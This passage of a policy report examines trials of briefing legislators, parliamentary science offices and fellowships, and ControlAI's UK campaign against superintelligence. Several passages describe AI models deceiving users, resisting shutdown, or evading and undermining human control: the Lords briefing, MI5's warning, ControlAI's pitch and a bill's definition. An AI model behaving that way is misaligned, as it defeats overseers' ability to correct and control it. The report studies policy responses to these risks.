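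The outcome was how many social media posts about COVID-19 contained research language, which software identified by searching for about 200 phrases such as "data shows". Legislators who received the emails published 24% more of these posts (95% confidence interval: 4% to 48%). Scott and colleagues estimate the increase at 789 posts, or about one for every four legislators in 16 months. If every office received all 75 emails, each extra post required nearly 290 emails.

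About 70% of legislators published no posts of this kind, and the emails did not clearly change that share. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misused a statistic would count as a success. But the true effect may be larger than the estimate, because legislators who received the emails may have passed the research on to colleagues in the comparison group.

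Unexpectedly, legislators who received the emails published 69% fewer posts about producing or sharing new knowledge. (The paper's abstract gives 31%, apparently a misreading of the 0.31 ratio in the results.) Scott and colleagues suggest that these offices may have felt that enough research already existed. If so, a digest that makes the evidence on AI risk look settled could weaken the case for funding more AI safety research.

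Each mailing also led to an average of two meaningful exchanges, such as a question, a request to meet or an invitation to testify. That is very few for about 3,000 offices, but one hearing appearance may help a campaign more than several hundred social media posts.

In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) sent state legislators a digest on harmful childhood experiences to test whether economic evidence and local data would increase engagement. They drew on a model by Brownson that divides communication with policymakers into source, message, channel and audience. The effects differed by party, so a digest that interests one party's legislators may interest the other's less.

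Scott and colleagues cite earlier trials in which emotional or threatening language, or a reference to the legislator's own state, made legislators more likely to open research sent by email. A warning about AI may therefore get a digest opened, but an organisation that judges its digest by open rate could pick a version that leads to no more reading or contact than the others.

### Information about voters' opinions

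Legislators who know the research may still be wrong about what their voters want. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion.

Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, reports that a coding error made his earlier results on the New Mexico trial incorrect. Those results had seemed to show that the information also spread between legislators, which would have made its total effect nearly twice as large. The trial is still good evidence that information about voters can change legislators' votes, but it does not add to Zelizer's evidence on cue-taking.

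Kalla and Porter later offered legislators information about their constituents' opinions, but few looked at it, and the study found no effect. Low take-up limits the effect of even persuasive information. If 10% of legislators open a report and it changes the votes of 20% of those readers, only 2% of all votes will change.

In the trial reported in *Call Your Legislator*, constituents contacted a random selection of Michigan state legislators about a specific bill, and the effect on legislators' votes was "substantial". Legislators can learn from a call what at least some voters want and, unlike from a survey, that those voters care enough to phone. The trial cannot show whether the calls worked by informing legislators or by pressuring them, but a campaign may not need to know.

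An opinion survey on AI safety would have the most effect if legislators learned something new from it. National polls have already shown wide support in both parties for keeping AI under human control, so a legislator who has seen them would learn little from a similar figure for one district. A survey on a specific bill would be more like the one in New Mexico, especially if respondents had to choose between AI safety and something else they value.

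### The trials compared

The trials measured such different outcomes that their effects cannot be ranked by size. The table lists them roughly by how close those outcomes are to law, starting with the closest.

| Remedy | Trial | Outcome | Effect | Distance from law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research session | Hjort and colleagues, Brazilian mayors | Use of reminders to taxpayers | +10.3 points among attenders (standard error 5.3), from 31.7% | A policy in force, though without a legislature |
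| Survey of constituents | Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | Votes on spending proposals | Much closer to local opinion | A vote |
| Contact from constituents | *Call Your Legislator*, Michigan | Votes on one bill | "Substantial" | A vote |
| Briefing on a bill | Zelizer, US state legislature | Cosponsorship | +5.4 points (1.1 to 9.6), from 8.1% | Public support for a bill |
| Briefing of an officemate | Zelizer, same legislature | Cosponsorship | +3.5 points (standard error 1.6), from 10.4% | Public support for a bill |
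| Matching with researchers | Research-to-Policy Collaboration, US Congress | Use of research in legislation | Positive, by the account in *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* | The wording of bills |
| Emailed fact sheets | Scott and colleagues, state legislators | Posts with research language | +24% (4% to 48%) | Public statements |
| Digests with economic evidence and local data | Purtle and colleagues, state legislators | Engagement with the material | Differed by party | Engagement with a message |

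None of these trials compared meetings with emails in the same legislature using the same outcome, so the apparent advantage of meetings in the table could come from the subject, the sender or the choice of outcome. Zelizer might have found some effect on cosponsorship if he had emailed his reports, and the pandemic emails may have influenced votes that Scott and colleagues did not study. A one-to-one meeting does have one clear advantage, because the legislator has to be there. Zelizer reached nearly everyone he approached, while most of the invited mayors skipped the session, and an email is even easier to ignore.

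### What carries over to AI safety

In most of these trials, politicians already had something specific to act on. Zelizer's legislators could sign a bill the same day, and the mayors could copy a template. Some AI safety proposals are similar, such as a bill modelled on California's SB 53, which a state legislator can cosponsor. None of the trials closely resembles a briefing that asks a legislator to worry about superintelligence without offering a bill to support, or one that asks for an international ban, which no single legislature can adopt.

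None of the trials measured whether a subject received more time in speeches, questions or hearings. Cosponsorship shows engagement and a position, but it adds almost nothing to a legislature's attention to the subject. Even the social media posts were about a pandemic that legislators were already discussing. The trials therefore provide fairly good evidence that information can affect what politicians do about an item already on the agenda. They provide almost no evidence that information can add an item to the agenda, which is what AI safety campaigners most need in many legislatures.

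Helping veterans and getting taxpayers to pay on time face little political opposition. AI safety has supporters in both parties, but also informed opponents. If briefings work mainly on legislators who already lean towards the sponsor, a briefing on an AI safety bill may gain the support of sympathetic members without changing the positions of the others. That would still be useful where many sympathetic members have not acted. For example, several members who had voiced alarm at briefings did not sign the May 2026 letter on Mythos.

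COVID-19 was a much more contested subject, and the emails still affected how legislators wrote about it. But using the language of research is easier for a legislator than voting against party colleagues, so this result only partly addresses the concern.

The largest difference between the veterans trial and AI safety is opposition from industry. Zelizer was nearly the only person supplying information in the trial, while AI companies brief legislators regularly and super PACs spend tens of millions of dollars on their elections. His estimates cover cases where one side, or no side, provides a briefing, but not cases where a lobbyist gives a different account the next day. The flawed bill gives some idea of what opposition can do, because a critical briefing appears to have reduced support for the bill even after the sponsor had fixed it. An opponent who finds a drafting error in an AI safety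 bill could probably do similar damage, so campaigners have good reason to check a bill's text before briefing anyone on it.

Who gives a briefing may matter as much as its content. In his second trial, Zelizer also had an advocate from a veterans' interest group brief some legislators. These briefings appear to have had very little effect, although the group represented a popular cause. Scott and colleagues cite research in which policymakers trusted university research more than material from advocacy groups and think tanks. These findings are discouraging for campaign organisations that do their own briefings. In AI policy, the closest equivalent to Zelizer's position would be a staff member of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, who could brief members on bills without asking them to support any.

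The type of evidence may also limit the effect. Brazilian officials changed their minds more when a study had a large sample, and several randomised trials supported the reminder letters. Advocates of AI safety can offer test results, incident reports and expert judgement, but no trial can measure how often superintelligence would escape control. Narrower questions, such as how often a model completed a simulated cyberattack, may be a better basis for a briefing because advocates can provide firmer evidence on them.

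Cue-taking is more encouraging for campaigners. If members also take cues from colleagues on AI bills, a campaign does not need to meet every member, and the best people to brief may be those whom colleagues already ask about technology. But members followed their officemates only on bills that reached the floor. Colleagues may have little reason to ask about an AI safety bill that never gets a vote, and most debates open to British backbenchers end without a decision.

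Researchers could test much of this by applying Zelizer's method to AI. They would list the AI bills in a legislature, draw a few at random for each legislator, and have a nonpartisan staff member explain them. Every legislator would receive a briefing, which should make the trial easier for a legislature to accept. Researchers could also have advocates or industry lobbyists brief some legislators, to measure how much the effect depends on who gives the briefing, and give others two opposing briefings, to measure how much of the effect remains when legislators hear both sides.

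The main difficulty would be getting a large enough sample. If the effect on AI bills were half that on veterans bills, a trial would need about four times as many pairs of legislators and bills, or nearly 5,000, to give an equally clear result. To supply that many pairs, a single chamber of 150 members would have to be considering 32 AI bills. States introduced an average of about 23 each in 2025, and many of those had little to do with safety, so several legislatures would need to take part. Researchers could also record speeches and questions on each bill's subject, as well as cosponsorship, to find out whether a briefing raises attention at all.

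## Parliamentary science offices, liaison schemes and fellowships

The trials in other policy fields mostly tested emails and meetings that researchers set up for the trials. Many legislatures have permanent staff who write digests, answer members' questions and find experts to give evidence. Some charities pay for scientists and engineers to work in legislators' offices. "Liaison office" here means any standing body or scheme that connects legislators with researchers in these ways. Apart from the randomised trial of researcher matching in the US Congress, the evidence on liaison offices comes mainly from interviews and counts of reports, staff and fellows.

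### How the UK services choose their subjects

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) works inside the UK Parliament, mainly for the select committees of both Houses. Its staff publish peer-reviewed briefings called POSTnotes, look out for emerging subjects, and run fellowships for researchers. According to POST's *Editorial policy*, the office's authors and head choose topics, sometimes after consulting parliamentary colleagues and the board. They consider how much time the authors have, parliamentary business, members' questions, topical issues, and developments in research and policy.

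Several of these criteria follow what Parliament is already doing. Select committees can also tell POST which subjects they want evidence on by publishing "Areas of Research Interest" (Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, *Latest research*). Outside experts can suggest a topic by email, but the University of Portsmouth's *Select committees currently accepting written evidence (compiled 5 August 2025)* (2025) warns that POST receives many such emails and cannot guarantee that it will take up a topic. POST could still raise a subject before members ask about it, since looking ahead is part of its job.

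Most of POST's work on AI has concerned AI policy in general. In 2020 its board approved POSTnotes on AI and healthcare and on distance learning, according to Bournemouth University (2020). POST published a general explainer on AI in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. In January 2024 it issued a glossary, a POSTnote on AI in education, and an overview of AI's policy implications, whose summary gives privacy, intellectual property and disinformation as examples of risks. A year later it published two notes on AI in mental healthcare. None of these publications has safety or loss of control in its title, although the explainer discusses autonomous systems. POST does not normally update its publications, so even a note that covered AI safety well in 2023 would now be out of date.

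The House of Commons Library and the House of Lords Library work more closely to the parliamentary timetable. They answer members' questions and write briefings for particular debates and bills.

### A digest written for one debate

The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing on autonomous AI systems for Lord Fairfax's short debate on 8 January 2026. The briefing opens with the text of his question and takes about 15 minutes to read.

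It first explains two ways in which people might lose control of AI:

- **Passive loss of control:** people stop supervising a system properly. Its decisions may be too fast or complex to follow, people may trust it too much, or companies may automate too far because their competitors do.
- **Active loss of control:** the system itself undermines human control. Someone could design it to do so, or it could happen because the system's behaviour conflicts with what its developers intended.

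The briefing reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. It then describes the AI Security Institute's work and the government's unfulfilled promise of legislation, and sets out proposals from outside organisations.

For the science, the Library relied heavily on the *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of governments commissioned after the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Ten of the briefing's first 18 notes cite it. This was a reasonable choice for a small staff with a deadline, but peers who read the briefing mostly got one panel's summary of the research. The briefing also says experts agree that AI systems cannot currently undermine human control, a claim that needed at least a qualification after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026.

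The proposals come from the Ada Lovelace Institute, ControlAI, RAND and the Center for AI Safety, all of which want more precautions. The section includes no AI developer and nobody who thinks the risk is exaggerated, though a note elsewhere cites an article arguing that it is. The selection suits a debate about how to keep AI under control. It also shows that a campaign can reach legislators through a neutral digest, since a peer who had never met ControlAI could learn from the Library that it wants a ban on superintelligence.

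The briefing came late in a series of events that had already drawn Parliament's attention to loss of control:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | The head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, warns of AI systems that may evade human oversight and control |
| 9 December 2025 | An MP asks a written question that repeats MI5's wording, and the Commons Library publishes a briefing on AI safety |
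| 10 December 2025 | MPs debate AI safety in Westminster Hall |
| 17 December 2025 | The AI minister answers the written question |
| 22 December 2025 or later | The Lords Library finishes its briefing |
| 8 January 2026 | Peers debate Lord Fairfax's question |

The Library's briefing quotes the minister's answer to the question of 9 December, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, and refers to the Westminster Hall debate. It cannot have caused that question or that debate, which came before it, or the debate for which the Library wrote it, which was already scheduled. A researcher who counted speeches on loss of control before and after the briefing's publication would find a rise, but the rise would come from the scheduled debate. The briefing may still have improved what peers said that day, or encouraged some of them to speak.

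### The office Congress closed

In the 1960s members of Congress began to worry that they could not properly judge the technology they were paying for. NASA's budget alone grew from $500 million to $1.9 billion in two years, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members.

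Heads of congressional committees requested studies from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, or roughly 33 a year, according to Transformer. It answered some requests quickly. Its longer studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The requesting committee received the full report, and all members of Congress could get a summary.

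Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, when Speaker Newt Gingrich was cutting Congress's own staff and budget, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *What is the OTA?* OTA cost $22 million a year by then, or about $45 million in today's money. For comparison, Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million lobbying on AI and other subjects in 2025, by Transformer's figures.

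OTA's closure is the closest thing to an experiment on a whole science office, since it removed one that had been working for two decades. But it was one of several cuts, and it came just after control of both chambers had passed to the other party. If Congress paid less attention to technology after 1995, researchers could not tell whether the cause was the loss of OTA, the loss of other staff or the new majority's priorities.

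Two other bodies still do some of this work. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions from members and committees and writes explanatory reports that make no recommendations. Much of what it writes for individual members is confidential, so its public reports are a poor guide to how often members ask about AI safety. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but no full replacement for OTA.

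European parliaments kept their equivalents of OTA. Germany's office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release, Transformer reports, well before POST's explainer. Austria's parliament commissioned an AI monitoring report from the Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute. The report, delivered in November 2024, warned about malicious code and personalised fraud, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). The European Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, is made up of members who choose which studies to commission, so a study needs politicians' support before it can start, as it did with OTA's board.

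### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Members of Congress have tried several times to revive OTA. *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment* (Martin, 2019) describes a bill that would have let any member request an assessment, weakening committee heads' control over OTA's topics. MeriTalk reports that Senators Ben Ray Luján and Thom Tillis later reintroduced it, with Representative Mark Takano introducing a House version. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million for OTA, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025). That is about 13% of its old budget, adjusted for inflation. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, estimates that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. Takano's office said it planned to reintroduce the bill.

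In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, published two draft bills that would build on the existing bodies. One of them, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would give GAO's science team a permanent basis in law, subject to renewal after ten years. Any member or committee could ask the team for research and briefings, including classified ones. The team would also look for important trends without waiting for a request, and at the start of each Congress it would tell every member which subjects it could analyse. These last two duties matter most for AI safety because they could draw the attention of members who had not thought to ask about it.

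The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology says in its fact sheet that the bill would "appropriate" $13.4 million a year. The draft bill only authorises that amount, so Congress would still have to vote to provide the money.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. Two congressional leaders would choose the advisor from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's science team. The advisor's office would provide assessments on request, help committees recruit technical staff, keep a database of fellows and hold monthly briefings. The briefings would include contributions from "leaders in technology industries", which could give AI companies another regular audience in Congress, unless the advisor also invited independent researchers.

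When the commission published the drafts, it was still looking for members to introduce them. Both contain wrong cross-references. For example, the clause in the second draft that sets a deadline for appointing the first advisor refers to the paragraph on removing an advisor. These errors are easy to fix, but Zelizer's trial suggests that even a corrected error can reduce support for a bill.

### Technologists in congressional offices

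Fellowships put an expert in a legislator's office for months. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress for a year, and says it has placed nearly 140 since 2015. The 15 who started in 2026 advise on AI, cybersecurity, energy and other subjects, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the first 130 fellows, or 27%, had become congressional staff by December 2025. Hiring is better evidence than praise from host offices that offices valued the fellows, because it uses a post and a salary that could have gone to someone else. But the offices may have valued them for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Of the five fellows hired in 2025, two have AI listed among their subjects, and none has AI safety.

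The most detailed evaluation is *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, for which Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. Seven fellows had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six had helped prepare hearings, five had joined meetings with visitors to the office, and only two had worked on bills. Fellows were especially useful in meetings with lobbyists, because they could tell when a technical claim was wrong. They also learned quickly, and some took on substantial work within two months.

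Based on these findings, a fellow could plausibly raise attention to AI safety through letters and better questions at hearings. Deep technical knowledge may not matter most. One fellow said being an activist had helped more than being an engineer, because the job was to find steps an office could take.

The interviews are much weaker evidence on whether the fellows made their offices more interested in technology. Shorr attributes seven of ten decisions to host a fellow to the member's committee assignments, so most hosts already worked on technology. One supervisor said offices would hire more technical experts as media coverage of technology grew, since politicians "naturally chase the news". By that account, press coverage raises both an office's attention to technology and its demand for fellows.

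Shorr asked supervisors whether a fellow had sparked new interests or changed the office's priorities. This was the question closest to whether fellows change a legislator's agenda, but the findings include no tally of the answers. TechCongress's founder helped shape the project, which Shorr says "did not focus on judging performance or probing for weakness". Suggestions for improving the programme went into a separate confidential report.

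### The dispute over who pays for AI fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds fellows for one or two years in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Rutgers University. It specialises in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, counts more than 50 placements and calls the institute one of the best bets in its field. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) repeats Horizon's own figure that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. People who apply for a policy fellowship usually want such a career, so many of them might have found one without Horizon.

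Horizon's funding has been more controversial than its results. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy. It received another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Both funders are linked to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who has identified with effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write AI laws.

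The *Examiner* points to export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow worked in favour of them at a House committee. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted another fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the *Examiner* asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

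Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows have a wide range of political views, and that host offices decide what fellows work on. It also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. A source close to the institute told the *Examiner* that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic claims about AI. By the *Examiner*'s count, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones.

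The critics have shown that the funders care about the subjects fellows work on, but not that a funder told a fellow what to do or that Banks would have acted differently without a fellow. It is also unclear whose interests the critics think the fellows serve. Stretton objected to influence from the AI industry, but export controls reduce some AI companies' sales. There is still a link with the industry, since Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in November 2023.

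Funders can influence Congress's agenda without giving instructions. The *Chronicle* found that most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, while only one specialised in space. An office that wanted free help on housing or water could not get it from Horizon. If offices do more work on the subjects their fellows specialise in, donors who choose those subjects affect what Congress spends time on, even when every fellow is impartial.

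The Foundation for American Innovation, which trains congressional staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship and has hosted Horizon fellows, faces similar questions about its funding. When critics pointed to its left-leaning donors, its president, Graves, replied that no funder provides more than 10% of its revenue, according to The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*. It also receives large gifts from conservative foundations. Keeping each donor's share small makes it harder for one donor to steer a programme, though it would not help if most of the donors wanted the same thing.

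Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself. The draft Tech FUTURES Act would partly do this by letting GAO employ science fellows for up to two years, with Congress instead of a donor paying their salaries.

### Pairing schemes and staff training

Pairing schemes take much less time. In the UK, the Royal Society matches scientists with parliamentarians and civil servants, and the scientists spend a few days in Westminster. Canada has a cross-party caucus on emerging technology that puts legislators in touch with experts, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. Such schemes mainly give legislators a contact they can phone later, perhaps when a bill or an accident makes AI safety urgent. An evaluation lasting a few months could miss this benefit, and over several years it would be hard to trace a question in parliament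 back to the pairing.

Universities also train congressional staff. Stanford HAI runs an annual boot camp, and the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* offered a course on Friday afternoons from October to December 2025. It covered how technology affects the implementation of laws, so staff could complete it without learning much about loss of control. Staff who spend their Friday afternoons on such a course are also likely to be interested in technology already.

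State legislatures may have more to gain from science fellowships, since many have few staff. In October 2025, people from 13 states met in Washington to discuss adding technology to their legislatures' science fellowships, according to TechCongress (2025). A fellow who works in the building might reach offices in the less professional legislatures, which engaged least in the email experiment on AI policy. The people at the meeting were not testing this.

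### Separating an office's effect from the demand for it

Legislators who use these services differ from those who don't, usually in ways that also affect their interest in AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI". If those legislators later ask more questions about AI, his advice may have helped, but they were already interested before their staff approached him.

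Suppose that offices with a fellow send ten letters a year about technology, and other offices send four. The difference of six may include letters that the host offices would have sent anyway. If the hosts would have sent eight without a fellow, because they sit on the relevant committees, the fellows added only two. Interviews with satisfied supervisors cannot establish how many letters the hosts would have sent on their own, because nobody observed the same office in the same year without its fellow.

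Most of the usual measures don't reliably show whether a science office's advice is useful. A count of requests to CRS or POST measures demand, and would rise after an AI accident even if the answers were useless. User surveys mainly reach people who chose to use the service. The draft Tech FUTURES Act would require an evaluation of GAO's science team before its ten years ran out, but the head of GAO and the team's own director would conduct it.

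Fellowships would be the easiest to test properly. If more offices wanted a fellow than a programme could supply, it could choose among equally suitable offices by lottery, then compare the letters, questions and hearings of those that did and did not get a fellow over the next two years. With 15 fellows a year, a clear result would take several years. POST could choose by lottery which of several suitable topics to cover first, then compare how often members raised each one. This would measure the effect of POSTnotes in general, but because AI safety is a single topic, it could not isolate the effect of a note on AI safety.

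Tracing a debate briefing's language in peers' speeches would be more practical. The distinction between passive and active loss of control and the Center for AI Safety's proposal for a "symmetric international off switch" would be useful markers. If peers who had never used these terms did so on 8 January, they probably got them from the briefing, although a campaigner could have supplied the same material. MI5's phrase about systems that evade human control would not work as a marker, because peers had already seen it in Lord Fairfax's question.

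## The campaign to brief UK parliamentarians on superintelligence

Since late 2024 ControlAI, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence, has tried to interest UK legislators in AI safety by meeting them one at a time and asking each to sign a statement. The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Some signatories later held debates and proposed legislation. The campaign had no comparison group, and nearly all its figures come from ControlAI or from people who work with it.

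### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started, so its advisers cold-emailed legislators to offer a 45-minute briefing. García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, keeps writing if nobody answers. Members receive so many messages that a reply often depends on an email arriving at the right moment. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask whether a colleague might also be interested.

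She starts with a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and shows the member the list of signatories, which includes the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then explains why they are worried. Developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its abilities line by line, so it can learn to deceive its users or resist being switched off without anyone programming it to. Many parliamentarians were very surprised to learn this. She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

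At the end comes a request to sign ControlAI's own statement, which has three parts:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings benefits, but superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.
- The UK should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

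Staff and MPs who saw the statement early on told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 legislators had signed by February 2026, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. But the statement asks for less than the word "extinction" suggests. Its first part reports what other people have said, and its last part asks the government to keep an existing promise, which is a fairly safe request for a Labour MP. It does not mention a ban, so a signature shows support for regulation and concern about superintelligence, but not necessarily support for ControlAI's main aim.

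After the signature, ControlAI asks for a public statement and then for action in Parliament. For example, the Labour MP Alex Sobel published *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* on the website LabourList (Sobel, 2025). García Martínez began to mention possible actions earlier in her briefings after a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Her experience fits the trials in other policy fields, where politicians who responded to information usually had a bill to sign or a policy to copy.

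### How many signed, and how fast

García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, mostly with a colleague. Legislators attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

By mid-May 2025 she had briefed just over 70 legislators, and one in three had signed. The rate later rose to about one in two, according to ControlAI's Andrea (2026). A post co-written by lgonza, of the group Torchbearer Community, gives the rate as 48.5%, excluding politicians who supported the campaign before their meeting.

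If 48.5% describes the whole campaign, the later meetings must have gone much better than the early ones. That rate would mean about 61 signatures from 126 briefings, with about 23 from the first 70 and 38 from the other 56, or roughly two in three. Some legislators from the early meetings may have signed months later, which would make the improvement smaller.

The advisers probably got better at explaining the subject, and later legislators could see that colleagues had already signed. Supporters had also begun to introduce ControlAI to other members. The introductions may be an example of the cue-taking that Zelizer found between officemates, but they probably also brought more people who were likely to agree into later meetings. García Martínez also mentions two causes outside the campaign: deepfakes had become a political issue, and AI was advancing visibly fast.

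Many signatures did not come directly from a briefing. If 48.5% of the campaign's roughly 160 meetings led to a signature, they would account for about 78 of the 125. The other 47 legislators may have signed by email or after talking to a colleague. The calculation is rough because some meetings were follow-ups and one meeting can include several politicians.

García Martínez says support grew in three stages. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, the next 30 or 40 came steadily, and after that support spread from one legislator to another "faster and faster". The published totals support only part of this account.

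| Date | Supporters | Approximate gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 | 3 to 4 |
| December 2025 | Just over 100 | 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |
| About September 2026 | "Over 125" | Close to zero |

*Monthly gains are calculated from the totals; the first total assumes that only people who had been briefed signed*

The number of signatories grew faster in the second half of 2025, and then growth slowed. The last total comes from an article in which Sobel announced his bill, and he may have used an old number. If it is correct, the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 led few more legislators to sign. Those most willing to sign may already have done so, or ControlAI may have turned from collecting signatures to drafting legislation.

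### What happened in Parliament

ControlAI was not behind all the parliamentary activity on superintelligence, and its role is easier to establish in some events than in others.

| Date | Event | Who helped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Westminster Hall debate on AI safety | PauseAI, reportedly |
| 8 January 2026 | Lords debate led by Lord Fairfax | ControlAI, by its own account |
| 29 January 2026 | Lords debate led by Lord Hunt on an international moratorium | ControlAI, which Lord Hunt thanked in the chamber |
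| 18 March 2026 | Amendment NC12 to a cybersecurity bill | Sobel drafted it with input from ControlAI |
| 8 September 2026 | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | ControlAI drafted it and Sobel introduced it |
| By 15 September 2026 | Letter from more than 70 MPs and peers supporting the bill | Unclear |
| 19 November 2026 | Commons debate led by Ben Lake | Unclear |

The December debate covered more than superintelligence. According to Westminster Brief, one speaker described medicines designed with AI before moving on to its harms, including a large cyberattack carried out almost entirely by AI. García Martínez lists MPs' calls that month for a ban among the signs that ControlAI's message was spreading, but PauseAI, a separate group that campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced AI, could make a similar claim.

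The best independent evidence of ControlAI's role is Lord Hunt's speech on 29 January, recorded by Parallel Parliament, in which he thanked the organisation for "the support it is giving me". He might have asked for the debate without that support. Three days earlier he had asked a minister about plans to regulate superintelligence. She replied that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether anyone could build it.

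Two other Labour peers asked about superintelligence in the same fortnight. On 22 January, Baroness Ritchie mentioned warnings of human extinction and asked when the government would legislate, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The minister, Lord Leong, said existing regulators would apply general principles such as safety and fairness. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive, and Lord Leong answered that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. It is unclear whether ControlAI had any part in either question.

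In the debate on 8 January, one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and promote an international ban. These demands closely match ControlAI's. But the peer described a lifelong interest in the subject that began with a book, *The Silicon Idol*, and he had first spoken about it in his twenties. A briefing may have given him specific demands, but it did not create his interest. In reply, the government pointed to the AI Security Institute's research and up to £15 million for work on keeping AI controllable, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

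### The amendment and the bill

Amendment NC12 would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. It would also have required a report on the possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru cosponsored the amendment. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

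The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. On 14 May the government carried the cybersecurity bill over into a new session (Parallel Parliament, 2026). There appears to be no published account of a decision on NC12. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch.

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new bill in the main Chamber at a busy time of day. That afternoon's business also included statements on Israel-Palestine and online safety, according to UK Parliament (2026).

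ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Its purposes include preventing such development within the UK. It would also restrict "precursors", resources someone could use to build superintelligence, and promote an international ban.

Its definition of superintelligence covers any AI system that could seriously damage UK security because it can evade, override or disable the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The system does not have to outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so one that was very good at hacking and poor at everything else might qualify. Both the bill and the amendment present superintelligence as a matter of national security, a subject that ministers are used to treating as urgent.

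*UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) explains that private members' bills rarely become law without government support, and that MPs often introduce them to raise awareness. Sobel's bill did fairly well at raising awareness. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered it in *Time* alongside American legislation, and Senator Sanders had announced a similar bill five days earlier. The press coverage was not due to ControlAI alone, because the summer's incidents had made the subject topical.

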